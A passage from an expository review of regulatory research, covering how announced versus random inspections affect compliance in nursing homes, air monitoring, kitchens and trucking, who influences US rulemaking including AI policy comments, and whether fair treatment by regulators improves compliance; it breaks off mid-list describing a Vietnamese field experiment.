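Survival would also rise and fall like this if homes took in healthier patients at certain times. Gandhi and colleagues therefore predicted each patient's survival from age, diagnoses and other facts known before admission, and found no detectable change in these predictions over the cycle. The pattern also held when they followed patients for a year, so the extra effort did more than delay deaths by a few weeks. Nearly all the effect came from patients in their first 90 days, when the risk of death is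 highest.

Homes might also have learned the exact date from a tip-off, as Southwest Airlines did. The published records give only the day an inspection ended, and inspections last about five days, so a rise in staffing during the visit looks like a rise beforehand. Gandhi and colleagues obtained the start dates through a freedom of information request and found no increase in the three weeks before inspectors arrived. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, are less sure because they consider the recorded start dates unreliable. They also note that health care managers often set staff schedules in advance, so extra nurses on the first day could mean that the home had prepared.

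Chen and Dillender measured how nursing homes responded to the visit itself. On the busiest day, the average home added 10.2 hours of nurses' work and 6.6 hours of nurse assistants' work, and admitted 9% fewer patients. Nearly all of these changes disappeared as soon as the inspection ended.

Inspectors therefore see homes at their best, but they can still tell better homes from worse ones. Chen and Dillender compared patients who lived closer to a highly rated home with those who lived closer to a poorly rated one, because distance affects where people go but should not affect how ill they are. Staying in a home with an above-median rating reduced deaths within 90 days by 0.8 percentage points, or about 5%. Such ratings can help a family choose between two homes, but they are less useful to a regulator that has to decide whether a home meets a minimum standard on an ordinary day.

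### What random dates would be worth

Gandhi and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to the data to estimate the effect of a different schedule. Each week, a home in the model weighs the burden of effort against the chance of an inspection. Inspectors' findings depend mostly on recent effort, with the current week counting for about three quarters, so a home has good reason to save its effort for weeks when a visit is likely. But each further increase in effort is harder than the last, and sudden changes are difficult.

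Random dates would raise average effort because effort rises more and more slowly as the risk of inspection rises. Suppose, for illustration, that a home's effort equals the square root of the weekly risk in percent. If the risk is 4% in half the weeks and zero in the rest, effort is 2 in those weeks and 0 in the others, for an average of 1. If the same number of inspections is spread evenly, the risk is 2% every week and effort is always about 1.4.

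The full model gives these results:

| Inspection schedule | Lives saved a year, compared with no inspections | Regulator's information about current quality |
|---|---|---|
| Current pattern | 886 | 56.3% |
| Same number, random dates | 978 | 54.8% |
| Same number, fixed dates | 771 | 56.3% |
| Current pattern, 25% more inspections | 1,112 | 58.9% |

In the last column, 100% would mean that the regulator always knew a home's quality exactly. Random dates give the regulator less information, as Varas and colleagues predicted, but the loss is small. A regulator would have to value each percentage point of information at about 62 lives a year to prefer the current pattern.

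Random dates save 92 more lives than the current pattern, an increase of about 10%. Lives saved rise almost in proportion to the number of inspections, so random dates save about as many additional lives as 10% more inspections would. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2025) put the figure at 12% in an earlier version of the paper.

The figure of 92 lives comes from a simulation, since nobody has tried fully random inspection dates in American nursing homes. The paper's 95% confidence interval of 88 to 96 is narrow partly because it leaves out the uncertainty in the link between effort and survival, whose standard error is about 15% of the estimate.

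A fully random schedule would also break the 15-month legal limit on gaps between inspections. With an average gap of 53 weeks and the same chance of a visit every week, about 29% of gaps would exceed the limit, and about one in seven would exceed two years. The harm from finding faults later is hard to judge, because the model leaves out both that harm and the benefit of correcting faults under the current system. A regulator could make its dates less regular within the legal limit, but it would gain less than 10%.

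### Cleaner air every sixth day

Unlike nursing homes, which have to guess when inspectors will come, American counties could look up the dates when the government would measure their air. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits for fine particles, and counties that exceed them face expensive restrictions on industry. To save money, the EPA let many monitoring sites run only one day in six, on a calendar it published in advance.

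In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to estimate particle levels around 1,193 of these sites on every day of the six-day monitoring cycle. The cycle makes this a good natural experiment because monitored days rotate through the week, and there is no obvious reason for weather or traffic to repeat every six days.

Particle levels were 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Zou found no such gap around sites that monitored every day, or around monitors for pollutants without a legal limit. At 490 monitoring sites that closed during the study period, a gap of about 2.1% disappeared after the closure, although it was still possible to tell from the calendar which days would have been monitored.

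The gap was much larger than average when a county was at risk of breaking the rules. It exceeded 7% if the previous month's particle level had been above the annual limit, and there was no gap if the level had been well below it. This suggests that local governments were involved, because they would have known the previous month's readings and factories usually would not. Many cities issue warnings on bad-air days that ask people to drive less and save energy. Zou found that cities were 10% more likely to issue a warning on a monitored day. That increase amounts to only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so it can hardly explain the whole gap.

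When a monitoring site closed, pollution rose on the one day in six when it had taken readings and barely changed on other days. Monitoring had improved the air, but mostly on the monitored days. Polluters seem to have cut emissions on those days without moving them to others.

The EPA's Office of Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, examined the years 2014 to 2020 in its *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025). It found that pollution was about 9% higher when sites on a one-day-in-three schedule were off, and about 4% higher when daily sites were off. Its result for one-day-in-six sites was inconclusive, whereas Zou had found a clear gap at those sites but no significant gap at the one-day-in-three sites.

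The two analyses covered different years, and Zou compared scheduled days, whereas the watchdog compared days when a site was actually on or off. A daily site has no scheduled days off, so a published calendar cannot explain the 4% gap there. Staff may have switched monitors off when they expected bad air, and *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) presents a method for detecting this. Equipment might also fail more often on polluted days. The watchdog stressed that its results did not indicate malicious behaviour at any particular site.

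Like a calendar, frequent monitoring data can give polluters advance notice. In 2017 Texas officials supplied a company with air readings every five minutes, and a national news organisation reported allegations that the company used them to adjust its emissions and keep pollution down at a nearby monitor. Oklahoma gave the same company similar access but withdrew it after receiving such an allegation.

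The EPA has agreed to limit circulation of the calendar to state, local and tribal monitoring agencies and their laboratories. This may not help much, because local governments are the parties Zou suspected of coordinating the response, and anyone who learns one monitoring date can work out the rest by counting forward or back six days at a time. Daily monitoring would leave no scheduled days off, but the EPA estimated in 1993 that it would cost $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for monitoring every sixth day.

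### Kitchens that saw the inspector coming

In Los Angeles County, hotels, food courts and grocery stores often contain several separate food businesses. If an inspector checks more than one on the same day, the first visit may alert the rest. In *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, Makofske (2018) studied 1,913 such businesses, comparing each one's inspections on days when it was the only one inspected with its inspections on days when inspectors also checked a neighbour.

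Inspectors found 7.75% more violations at a business when it was the only one inspected than when others were inspected too, and 16.3% more of the most serious kind. Serious violations are rare, so the 16.3% increase amounts to about one extra per 36 inspections. The real effect of a warning is probably larger, because the records do not show which business was inspected first, so businesses that had no warning are counted as warned. If an inspector always visited two businesses, half of those counted as warned would have had no warning, and the true effect would be about twice the measured one.

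An inspector with several kitchens to check might also hurry, which would produce the same pattern. Makofske does not rule this out in Los Angeles, but later evidence from Las Vegas makes it less likely to be the only explanation. There, the same business had more violations when it was inspected first, mainly of kinds staff could correct quickly.

The pandemic led to a more abrupt change in Maricopa County, Arizona. In May 2020 the county began inspecting the kitchens of hospitals, nursing homes and similar places by video appointment, while most other food businesses still had surprise visits. *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* (Makofske, 2024) compared 505 businesses that had video inspections with 9,663 that did not.

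An inspector on a video call may miss things that would be obvious in person. To separate this from the effect of the appointment, Makofske looked at five violations that inspectors check with a thermometer or a sanitizer test strip in both kinds of inspection. Video inspections found 53% fewer of them than the earlier average of 24 per 100 inspections. When surprise visits resumed, the number returned to its earlier level.

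Most of the drop appeared at the first video inspection, before managers could have learned to run a safer kitchen by doing the tests themselves. None of it lasted, so learning probably doesn't explain it. The video format is a more plausible influence, because the manager held the thermometer and may have been able to steer the inspector towards the colder refrigerator. The 53% could therefore partly reflect the format as well as the appointment.

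Makofske also counted violations of every kind. Video inspections found 41% fewer than before, but the first surprise visit afterwards found 28% more than the average before the pandemic. Managers may have relaxed once they expected to know the date of every inspection. But the businesses with video inspections were mostly hospitals and care homes, and the pandemic may have strained their kitchens more than others. Comparing them with other businesses of the same permit type reduces this problem but does not remove it.

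Businesses varied a good deal in how they responded. Of 108 lower-risk businesses with perfect earlier records, 88% had another perfect result at the first surprise visit. Makofske suggests inspecting such businesses less often and using the time for high-risk kitchens with serious violations.

### Announced checks that worked

The US agency that regulates trucking holds four large roadside inspection campaigns a year, announces the dates of three of them months ahead, and publishes which rules inspectors will focus on. Andrew Balthrop and Alex Scott studied nearly 10 million truck inspections from 2012 to 2016 and compared the periods around announced and unannounced campaigns.

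*Many Truckers Will Stay Home During This Week's Inspection Blitz* (Gordon, 2022) reports that maintenance violations fell by 1.8% over the two months around an announced inspection campaign on vehicles. Violations by drivers, such as working too many hours, fell by 1.2% for two weeks around a campaign on drivers. Balthrop and Scott found no similar improvement around unannounced campaigns.

Large fleets improved most. Small firms with old trucks often parked them until the inspectors had gone. Gordon reports that 14 to 16% of single-truck firms stayed off the road, while the Canadian Trucking Alliance's *Announced Truck Inspection Campaigns Make Lasting Gains* gives about 5% for the same study. Keeping the worst trucks at home reduces the number of violations inspectors find, even if nobody has repaired anything. But the Alliance also reports that maintenance was already better at least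 30 days before a campaign, when owners had no reason to hide their trucks.

Balthrop and Scott favour announcements because large fleets do most of the driving. The largest 1% of firms accounted for 59% of the miles in 2016. Evidence on crashes would strengthen the case, since a 1.8% fall in violations is small and may not prevent many crashes.

In Minneapolis, where announced and surprise inspections alternated, the announced ones began with a long interview in which the inspector discussed the kitchen's particular hazards with the manager. The later surprise visits provide the test that the Salt Lake Valley experiment lacked. *Beneficial Effects of Implementing an Announced Restaurant Inspection Program* gives the share of inspections at which inspectors recorded each violation:

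| Violation | Surprise visits before | Announced visits | Surprise visits after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager lacked food safety knowledge | 43% | 46% | 30% |
| Food not protected from cross-contamination | 20% | 14% | 9% |
| Food-contact surfaces not clean | 32% | 25% | 40% |

In restaurants with an announced inspection, managers' knowledge and protection from cross-contamination both improved significantly, while neither changed significantly in restaurants without one. Surfaces were cleaner on the announced day but, if anything, dirtier afterwards than before, though the difference between before and after could be due to chance (p = 0.08). These results are what one would expect if staff cleaned the counters for the visit but learned something from the interview.

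Inspectors could give priority to restaurants with problems, and those that received announced visits started out with worse records. Some would probably have improved anyway, but that alone should only have brought them roughly level with the other restaurants, whose rates over the whole period were 38% for knowledge and 16% for cross-contamination. They ended up well below both. Customers' reports of food poisoning are harder to reconcile with a success. They became more frequent after the announced visits and were more than three times as frequent as at restaurants without them. The restaurants with announced visits were larger and served more people, which may explain why they had more reports but not why the reports increased.

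### Why notice helps in some places and harms in others

Some improvements last without further effort, while others have to be kept up every day. A truck owner who replaces worn brakes before a campaign still has good brakes a month later, and a manager who has learned why raw chicken belongs on the bottom shelf may remember it. A nursing home that adds nurses, however, has to keep paying them. The truck results fit this explanation well, since the gains in maintenance lasted about two months and the gains in drivers' conduct, which depends on daily choices, lasted only two weeks.

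An organisation with notice of inspections can also learn when it is safe to relax, as a nursing home can after a recent inspection. A trucking firm cannot learn this from an announced campaign, because ordinary roadside inspections continue during the rest of the year. The campaign adds a few days of high inspection risk without removing the risk on other days, so it is more like the guaranteed audits of Indonesian roads than the predictable visits to Chilean fish markets.

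The Minneapolis programme combined notice with teaching, so its results do not show that notice alone would have helped. The later surprise visit gave restaurants a reason to keep up what they had learned. The video inspections in Maricopa County also required an appointment and an active manager, but the next inspection was usually by appointment too.

A driver with one truck can stay off the road for the three days of an announced campaign, but a company with thousands of trucks would lose too much business, so it repairs them instead. Announced campaigns therefore work best on companies that cannot stop operating, and are likely to miss some of the oldest trucks.

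## Who is heard when rules are written, and what changes

Notice-and-comment rulemaking creates a public record of draft rules, comments and final rules. Researchers can compare these to see who asked for what and who got it, and they have argued for decades about whether business gets more than other commenters.

### Does business get its way?

Early studies found little sign that public comments change the substance of rules. In the 1990s the political scientist Marissa Golden examined about ten rules from several agencies. Most changed after the comment period, but the core of the policy changed in only one, as Wagner, West and colleagues (2021) recount in *Deliberative Rulemaking*.

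*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that only business commenters influenced the content of final rules, and that their influence grew with their share of the comments.

These results can be reconciled because Golden asked how large the changes were, while Yackee and Yackee asked whom they favoured. Business could win most of the changes even if they were small. *When Will They Listen?*, which looks at rules with a large economic impact, reports that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests for clearer wording succeeded more than half the time, and requests for a different policy succeeded significantly less often.

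In *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, Yackee (2006) studied forty rules and 1,444 comments and found that interest groups had less influence when Congress was paying attention.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a response to the financial crisis, required so many new rules that researchers could study comments on a much larger scale, using computers to compare the texts. Daniel Carpenter, who helped devise the strict test for capture, worked on one such study with several colleagues. They found that wealthier organisations were more likely to comment on financial rules and had more success in changing them.

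Money seems to work largely by paying for better comments. In *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)*, Libgober and Rashin (2023) ask why regulators would listen to comments, since they do not face elections. They read comments on high-stakes financial rules and found that most supplied information, while few threatened to involve the courts or Congress. In a 2026 working paper on the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, Kinnard finds that the agency responds more to the quality of a comment than to the power of the member of Congress who sends it. This is partly good news, because the point of consultation is to get information, but a bank can afford to produce far more of it than its customers can.

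### Measuring influence

Researchers have traditionally measured influence by reading each comment, noting whether it asks for more or less regulation, and checking whether the final rule moved in that direction. Computers can search for something more specific, such as wording that appears in the comment and the final rule but not in the draft.

*DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark for AI tools that help people comment on rules, used a language model to classify 1,000 pairs of comments and rule provisions. The final rule adopted the comment's phrasing in 13.8% of pairs and addressed the commenter's concern in different words in another 15.8%. The agency rejected the suggestion in 35.4%, and the rest showed no evidence of influence. The sample included only provisions the agency had changed or added, so the success rate for comments in general is presumably lower.

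In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) matched comments to individual requirements in EPA rules, such as a deadline or an emission limit. The agency revised 69% of the requirements that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the others. Much of this gap may reflect differences between rulemakings, because within a single rulemaking the link between comments and revisions was too weak to distinguish from chance. The agency was about as likely to revise requirements that commenters supported as those they opposed, and most of its revisions were to requirements that no commenter in the data had addressed.

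That last finding is probably exaggerated. More than half of the comments EPA receives consist only of an attachment, a format many organisations use, and Fan and Yao recovered just 1,634 attachments from the rulemakings they studied. Some requirements that seem to have drawn no comment may therefore have drawn several from companies.

Even when a final rule changes in the way a comment requested, the comment may not have caused the change. The agency may have found the problem itself or heard about it from someone else. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, also raises the possibility that groups choose campaigns they expect to win. This would make campaigning look effective even if it achieved nothing.

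Disagreement does not prove a lack of influence either. Suppose an agency plans to limit a pollutant to 10 units, but a firm privately persuades it to propose 30. The firm then files a comment asking for 40, and the agency refuses. A study of comments would record a defeat for the firm, even though it had tripled its limit. If an agency instead wants 30, proposes 10 to leave room for concessions, and moves to 30 after the firm comments, the same study would record a victory for the firm, although the agency got what it wanted.

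### What happens before the proposal

*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) examines the stage before a proposed rule is published, using the logs of letters, calls and meetings that EPA kept while it wrote 90 rules on toxic air pollutants. The agency averaged 178 contacts with outside groups per rule during that stage. Industry had an average of 84 informal contacts per rule and another 86 exchanges about formal requests for information. State regulators had nine informal contacts per rule, and public interest groups had 0.7, or about one for every 120 from industry.

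The comment period was less one-sided, with an average of 35 comments from industry and 2.4 from public interest groups. But more than half the rules received no comments from public interest groups.

EPA officials had a practical reason to talk to industry first. One told Coglianese that the agency would otherwise write ridiculous rules, because "we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating". A company official described spending about nine months on a 300-page draft regulation, with technical data, and sending it to EPA before the agency had really started work.

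After EPA published a proposal, commenters raised an average of 22 significant issues, and the agency made changes on 13 of them. Of the significant changes, 83% weakened the rule. EPA rejected about a third of the comments that asked for a weaker rule and more than half of those that asked for a stricter one.

These figures are rough. EPA usually did not name the commenter behind a change, so the researchers assumed that industry had asked for every change that weakened a rule. The students who classified the changes often disagreed, and the method could not distinguish trivial changes from important ones. Wagner and colleagues also suggest that EPA may have proposed very strict rules because it expected pressure to weaken them.

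Tai (2016), in *Harnessing Industry Influence*, recommends that regulators deliberately start with a rule that is too strict. Industry then has a strong reason to produce evidence against it, and its influence pulls the rule back towards what the public would want. Shutting industry out would avoid its bias but lose its evidence. A legislature can create such a starting point by writing a harsh default that takes effect if the agency misses its deadline, as Congress did in a 1984 law on hazardous waste. The approach depends on officials who are willing to start out tough and then change their minds, and it could leave an industry with an unreasonable rule if the evidence arrives late.

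*Deliberative Rulemaking* covers 125 rules from three agencies. EPA's rules on testing chemicals followed a pattern similar to that of its air office, averaging 28 contacts before the proposal, eight during the comment period and 15 afterwards. The agency in effect negotiated these rules with manufacturers. At OSHA, by contrast, so many well-organised groups took part that rulemaking became paralysed.

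### Information capture

In a 2010 article, Wagner explained how participation could overwhelm an agency, and called the result information capture. In general, a group can challenge a rule in court only on points that someone raised in comments, and the agency must answer significant comments or risk losing in court. A careful lawyer therefore raises every objection in as much detail as possible, and faces no penalty for length. Officials then spend most of their time on whoever sends the most material, while groups with small budgets drop out because they cannot afford to read it all.

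Information capture can happen even if each company is only protecting its right to sue. It leaves the regulator with more work than it can manage, unlike soft capture, in which a regulator saves itself work by passing on a firm's study.

*Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research that fits this account. Individuals tended to send mass comments with little new information, while organised interests sent huge ones that seemed aimed at "packing the record" for later lawsuits.

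The air pollution rules also provide some support. EPA made more weakening changes when industry filed more comments (a correlation of 0.56). But it also made more when public interest groups filed more comments, probably because comments from both sides tend to rise together. Complicated rules may attract more comments and more corrections, so the correlation is weak evidence that more comments by themselves lead to more concessions.

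### Drafting the rule together

Negotiated rulemaking is the American version of joint drafting. The agency sets up a committee of affected groups, which tries to agree on a draft before the usual comment period. The Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking* explains that members work out their priorities and make trade-offs until they reach a text they can all accept. Philip Harter, a lawyer and later the main architect of the Negotiated Rulemaking Act of 1990, argued in 1982 that this would save time and money, reduce conflict and produce more legitimate rules.

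In *Assessing Consensus*, Coglianese (1997) found that negotiation neither saved much time nor reduced lawsuits, the two promised benefits that are easiest to measure. Six of the 12 negotiated rules that EPA had adopted ended up in court, a higher rate than for EPA rules in general. Coglianese suggests that negotiation can create new disputes, such as over who sits on the committee and whether the agency has kept to the agreement.

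The twelve rules show that negotiation doesn't reliably prevent lawsuits, but they are too few to show that it causes them. The comparison should, if anything, have favored negotiation, because under the Act, agencies must consider whether a committee is likely to reach consensus before they set one up.

Harter replied that Coglianese had counted unfairly, because some of the delay came after the committees had finished, and some of the lawsuits were minor or had little to do with what the committees had agreed. Treating those cases differently made negotiation look considerably faster. Coglianese (2001) answered in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* that the argument about delay works only if researchers treat ordinary rules the same way, since those also stall in an agency after the hard decisions are made.

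Laura Langbein and Neil Kerwin found better evidence for the defenders when they interviewed people who had taken part in EPA rulemakings. Participants in negotiated rulemakings were more satisfied with the process and the result than participants in ordinary ones, and said they had learned more. These are real benefits, but they differ from the faster rulemaking and reduced conflict that Harter had promised. The interviews also covered only participants, so they cannot show what people who did not take part thought of negotiated rules.

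Tai adds that negotiation may reduce the information an agency receives. If every member can block the draft, each firm has less influence over the result, and so less reason to pay for new research that might change it.

### Answering comments without following them

An agency can show that it has heard a comment without doing what the comment asks. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and checked whether the binding text had changed wherever the agency cited a comment. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) reports that in about two-thirds of these citations, the text had not changed. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups.

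Love's explanation is that agencies cite comments to build a record they can defend in court while keeping control of the policy. The law encourages this. Levin (2025) describes how the Supreme Court, in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), recast the duty to respond to significant comments as a procedural requirement. A large company is more likely to sue than a private citizen, so officials have good reason to answer its points carefully even if they reject them all. *When Will They Listen?* similarly reports that agencies gave much more detailed answers to objections about a rule's legal basis but rarely changed the policy because of them.

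Counting how often an agency mentions a company will therefore greatly overestimate the company's influence. Love's result also counts against the strongest form of the information capture theory, since agencies evidently can read a long submission from a rich organisation and still say no. But answering those submissions took time that officials could not spend looking for evidence nobody had sent.

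### Who supplied evidence on AI

Tran and colleagues looked for signs of information capture in AI policy, where companies know much that officials do not. They collected 40 federal requests for input on AI from ten agencies, including proposed rules and general requests for information. They kept only requests that had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance.

The search produced 13,698 comments. The researchers set aside 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. They then removed duplicates and unusable files, which left 2,664 comments. Language models extracted the sources each comment cited, and the team checked samples by hand.

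If companies were capturing agencies by flooding them with technical material, their comments should have contained more of it than other people's. They contained less. A business comment of average length cited about four sources. The table shows how often other groups cited sources in comments of the same length:

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
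| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.2* |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8* |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1* | 3.3 |
| Businesses | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

*Businesses = 1. An asterisk marks a difference from businesses that could easily be due to chance.*

Businesses cited mostly websites, while the trade associations that often represent them cited many more laws and government documents. Tran and colleagues suspect that companies describe their experience and leave the legal case to their associations.

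The researchers had also expected companies to cite their own work more than other groups did, as food companies had in an earlier study of public health consultations, but they found no reliable difference. More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis cited themselves at least once, and 38 of them accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it was in preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities. But preprints made up 42% of all the research that commenters cited.

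Tran and colleagues conclude that little supports the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. They think any danger comes from a few organisations of various kinds that keep introducing their own evidence, not from industry as a whole. They describe civil society groups as "honest brokers", a term for experts who widen officials' choices, and companies as advocates who narrow them. The data support the conclusion about capture better than these labels, because an organisation can cite fifty varied sources in favour of a single policy, and the researchers did not record which policies the comments supported or how they used their sources.

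The method also makes information capture harder to detect. The theory is about volume, but the main comparison holds length constant, and businesses filed more comments than any other group. The team excluded reports and other documents attached to comments, which is where a company trying to overload the record would put most of its material. A company's most valuable information, such as its own test results, may be unpublished, leaving nothing to cite. The study makes it unlikely that companies are overwhelming AI officials with references, but it cannot show whether the officials received balanced evidence, or what they did with it, since many of the requests have not yet led to regulation.

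### Meetings and rules that leave no comments

Tran and colleagues point out that the AI industry has a large advantage over other groups in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress, which a study of comments does not cover. Private meetings are the most serious gap, because a company can say things there that it would not put in a public file.

Researchers can see part of this activity at the White House, where an office reviews important rules before agencies issue them. *Science Use in Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2015) cites a count by Steven Croley, who found that narrow interests took part in more than 80% of that office's meetings with outsiders and were the only outsiders in 56%. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules that went through the review. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied,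 but not when only public interest groups did. Business groups may have chosen to lobby on rules that were likely to change anyway, a weakness this finding shares with the evidence from comments. Still, it suggests that the imbalance extends beyond the comment period.

Agencies issue other rules without taking public comment. *Access Denied* (Minovi and Choiniere, 2025) found that six science agencies issued roughly 600 final rules in the first six months of the second Trump administration and skipped public comment on 182 of them. Courts may later overturn some of these rules, but *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, 2026) notes that by then they may already have had effects, such as giving some industries more time to comply.

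Influence is hardest to detect when it prevents a rule. Yackee (2012), in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, distinguishes lobbyists who try to shape a proposal in off-the-record conversations from those who try to keep the subject off the agency's agenda. If the second group succeeds, the agency never publishes a draft, so researchers have nothing to compare.

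## Whether being heard makes organisations comply

Public comments seldom change the core of a rule, but organisations may obey it more readily if officials listened to them first, whatever it requires. If so, the case for consultation is considerably stronger, because listening to a firm usually costs much less than inspecting it.

### Voice and influence

In 1975 the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker argued that people judge a procedure by how much control it gives them. They distinguished control over the process, meaning the chance to present one's case, from control over the decision. A restaurant owner who explains a bad hygiene rating to an attentive officer has a voice, but has influence only if the explanation can change the rating.

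If being heard is enough to make firms comply, a regulator can listen carefully, concede nothing and still benefit. But if firms comply better only when they get their way, the regulator has to make concessions to improve compliance, which may amount to regulatory capture.

Later psychologists added other marks of a fair procedure, such as consistency, impartiality, accuracy, respect for people's rights and a way to correct mistakes. Tom Tyler built these into a theory of obedience in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). He argued that fair treatment leads people to see an authority as legitimate, and that they then feel they ought to obey even when they are unlikely to be caught. Tyler interviewed Chicago residents by telephone in two rounds. *Procedural Justice in Policing* reports that those who considered the police legitimate were more law-abiding by their own account, even after allowing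 for age, gender, race, income and education.

### Australian nursing homes

*Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1996) reports the first quantitative test of this theory on organisations. In 1987 the Australian government took over inspecting nursing homes and introduced 31 new standards. A team of at least two inspectors spent an average of six and a half hours in each home, then discussed its draft ratings with the staff before finishing the report. Inspectors returned to 341 of the study's original 410 homes, mostly after 18 to 20 months, and the researchers asked the managers who were still in their jobs how fairly the inspectors had treated them.

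The main analysis covered 192 homes and measured how far each had improved since its first inspection. Managers' overall sense of fairness did not significantly predict improvement. Each extra point on a ten-point scale was associated with 0.15 more standards met (standard error 0.20). Fairness did predict whether managers liked the inspection programme (correlation 0.54), and much better than the home's latest ratings did (0.15). Fair treatment thus seems to have made the programme more popular, but it did not clearly make the homes better.

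One part of the fairness scale, which Thibaut and Walker had emphasised, did predict improvement. Homes improved more if their managers felt they had some control over the inspection. But the questions about control covered both voice and influence. While 71% of managers agreed that inspectors had taken notice of what they said, only 49% agreed that it had affected the ratings. Because the scale combined the two, the study cannot show which of them mattered.

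Managers also answered these questions after the second inspection, so those whose homes had just done well may have remembered the inspectors as better listeners. Or assertive managers may have talked inspectors into higher ratings. Makkai and Braithwaite doubt that this explains much, because independent inspectors rating the same homes agreed closely, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.96.

The inspectors' style had a clearer effect than overall fairness. Homes improved more when their inspectors said they often used praise, such as crediting staff for solving a problem. A home whose inspector scored one standard deviation above average on the praise scale would be expected to meet about 1.5 more standards. *Trust and Compliance* (Braithwaite 1994), a related study, found that homes also improved more when inspectors trusted them. But inspectors were more distrustful of homes that were at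 risk of getting worse, so this link may partly reflect their ability to predict which homes would improve.

Fear of punishment predicted improvement no better than fairness did. Braithwaite and Makkai's earlier analysis of the same homes, *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, found some evidence that homes complied better if managers thought inspectors would detect violations, but none that the likelihood or severity of penalties mattered.

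### Small correlations

Most other research concerns individuals dealing with the police or the courts. Walters and Bolger (2018), in *Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law*, pooled 64 studies with about 112,000 participants:

| Correlation between | All studies | Studies that followed people over time |
|---|---|---|
| Fair treatment and legitimacy | 0.47 | 0.37 |
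| Legitimacy and compliance | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Fair treatment and compliance | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Fair treatment correlates fairly strongly with legitimacy but only weakly with compliance. If half of all people obey some rule, a correlation of 0.10 would mean that 55% of those who felt better treated obey it, against 45% of the rest. At 0.06, the figures would be 53% and 47%.

In the studies that followed people over time, fair treatment had no detectable effect on compliance except through legitimacy. This is roughly what Tyler's theory predicts, but the effect is bound to be small, because fair treatment only partly determines legitimacy and legitimacy only partly determines compliance. The 0.06 estimate also comes from only eight samples, mostly of prisoners, suspects, young offenders and school pupils.

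*Motivating compliance behavior among offenders* (Murphy, Bradford and Jackson, 2016) surveyed 359 Australian tax offenders three times, and its sample was the closest to business regulation. Fair treatment had a correlation of 0.57 with legitimacy but only 0.11 with compliance.

Two surveys of businesses give the theory partial support. Berkel, Estmann and Rand (2021), in *Local governance quality and law compliance*, followed 361 manufacturers in Mozambique from 2012 to 2017. Firms reported better compliance, such as giving workers formal contracts, when they also reported better access to legal documents, more predictable laws and regular meetings with officials. Firms that saw the government as legitimate also reported better compliance, but legitimacy did not explain the link between meetings and compliance. Firms reported both their compliance and these conditions themselves, and growth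 might lead a firm both to meet officials and to write contracts.

In *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior*, Rorie, Simpson and colleagues asked business professionals how they would act in hypothetical situations involving environmental law. Fairness and legitimacy made a difference only for managers who dealt directly with regulators.

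### Does fair treatment cause obedience?

Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep argued in 2017 that none of this research had plausibly shown that fair treatment by the police makes people obey the law. They reviewed newer studies in *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (2020) and reached much the same conclusion. Someone who respects authority may describe officials as fair and also obey the law, without either causing the other.

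Tyler replied that experiments and other causal studies, many from outside policing, gave enough support to go ahead with reform. But Nagin and Telep say their objection goes beyond a shortage of randomised trials. They think a lifetime of family, community and history shapes people's view of the law, so a few polite encounters with officers are unlikely to change it much. One of Walters's own studies is consistent with this view. Among 1,142 young offenders, belief in the law's legitimacy at 18 predicted how fair they thought their treatment was at 19, but perceived fairness at 18 did not predict belief in legitimacy a year later.

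Some evidence from policing favours Tyler. Walters and Bolger describe a 2013 review which found that police programmes using fairer dialogue with the public improved a combined measure of compliance and cooperation. But the programmes did not make people see the police as more legitimate, so any improvement they caused did not come about in the way the theory predicts.

The objection about a lifetime of influences is probably weaker for regulation. Nagin and Telep are most sceptical about predatory crimes such as theft and assault, which people condemn whatever they think of the police. Few people have moral convictions about technical rules, such as how far sacks of chemicals should stand from a warehouse wall, so managers' opinions of the regulator may have more effect on whether they comply, especially if the regulator is new to the industry.

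### An experiment on Vietnamese firms

What appears to be the only randomised test on firms comes from Malesky and Taussig, in *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies*. It concerned a draft Vietnamese regulation to protect workers who handle hazardous chemicals. A business association with close ties to the government sent teams to 1,200 firms, which the researchers had randomly divided into three groups:

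- 517 firms received the draft, watched a video about its main clauses and answered questions about how to improve it
- 295 firms received the same information, but nobody asked for their views
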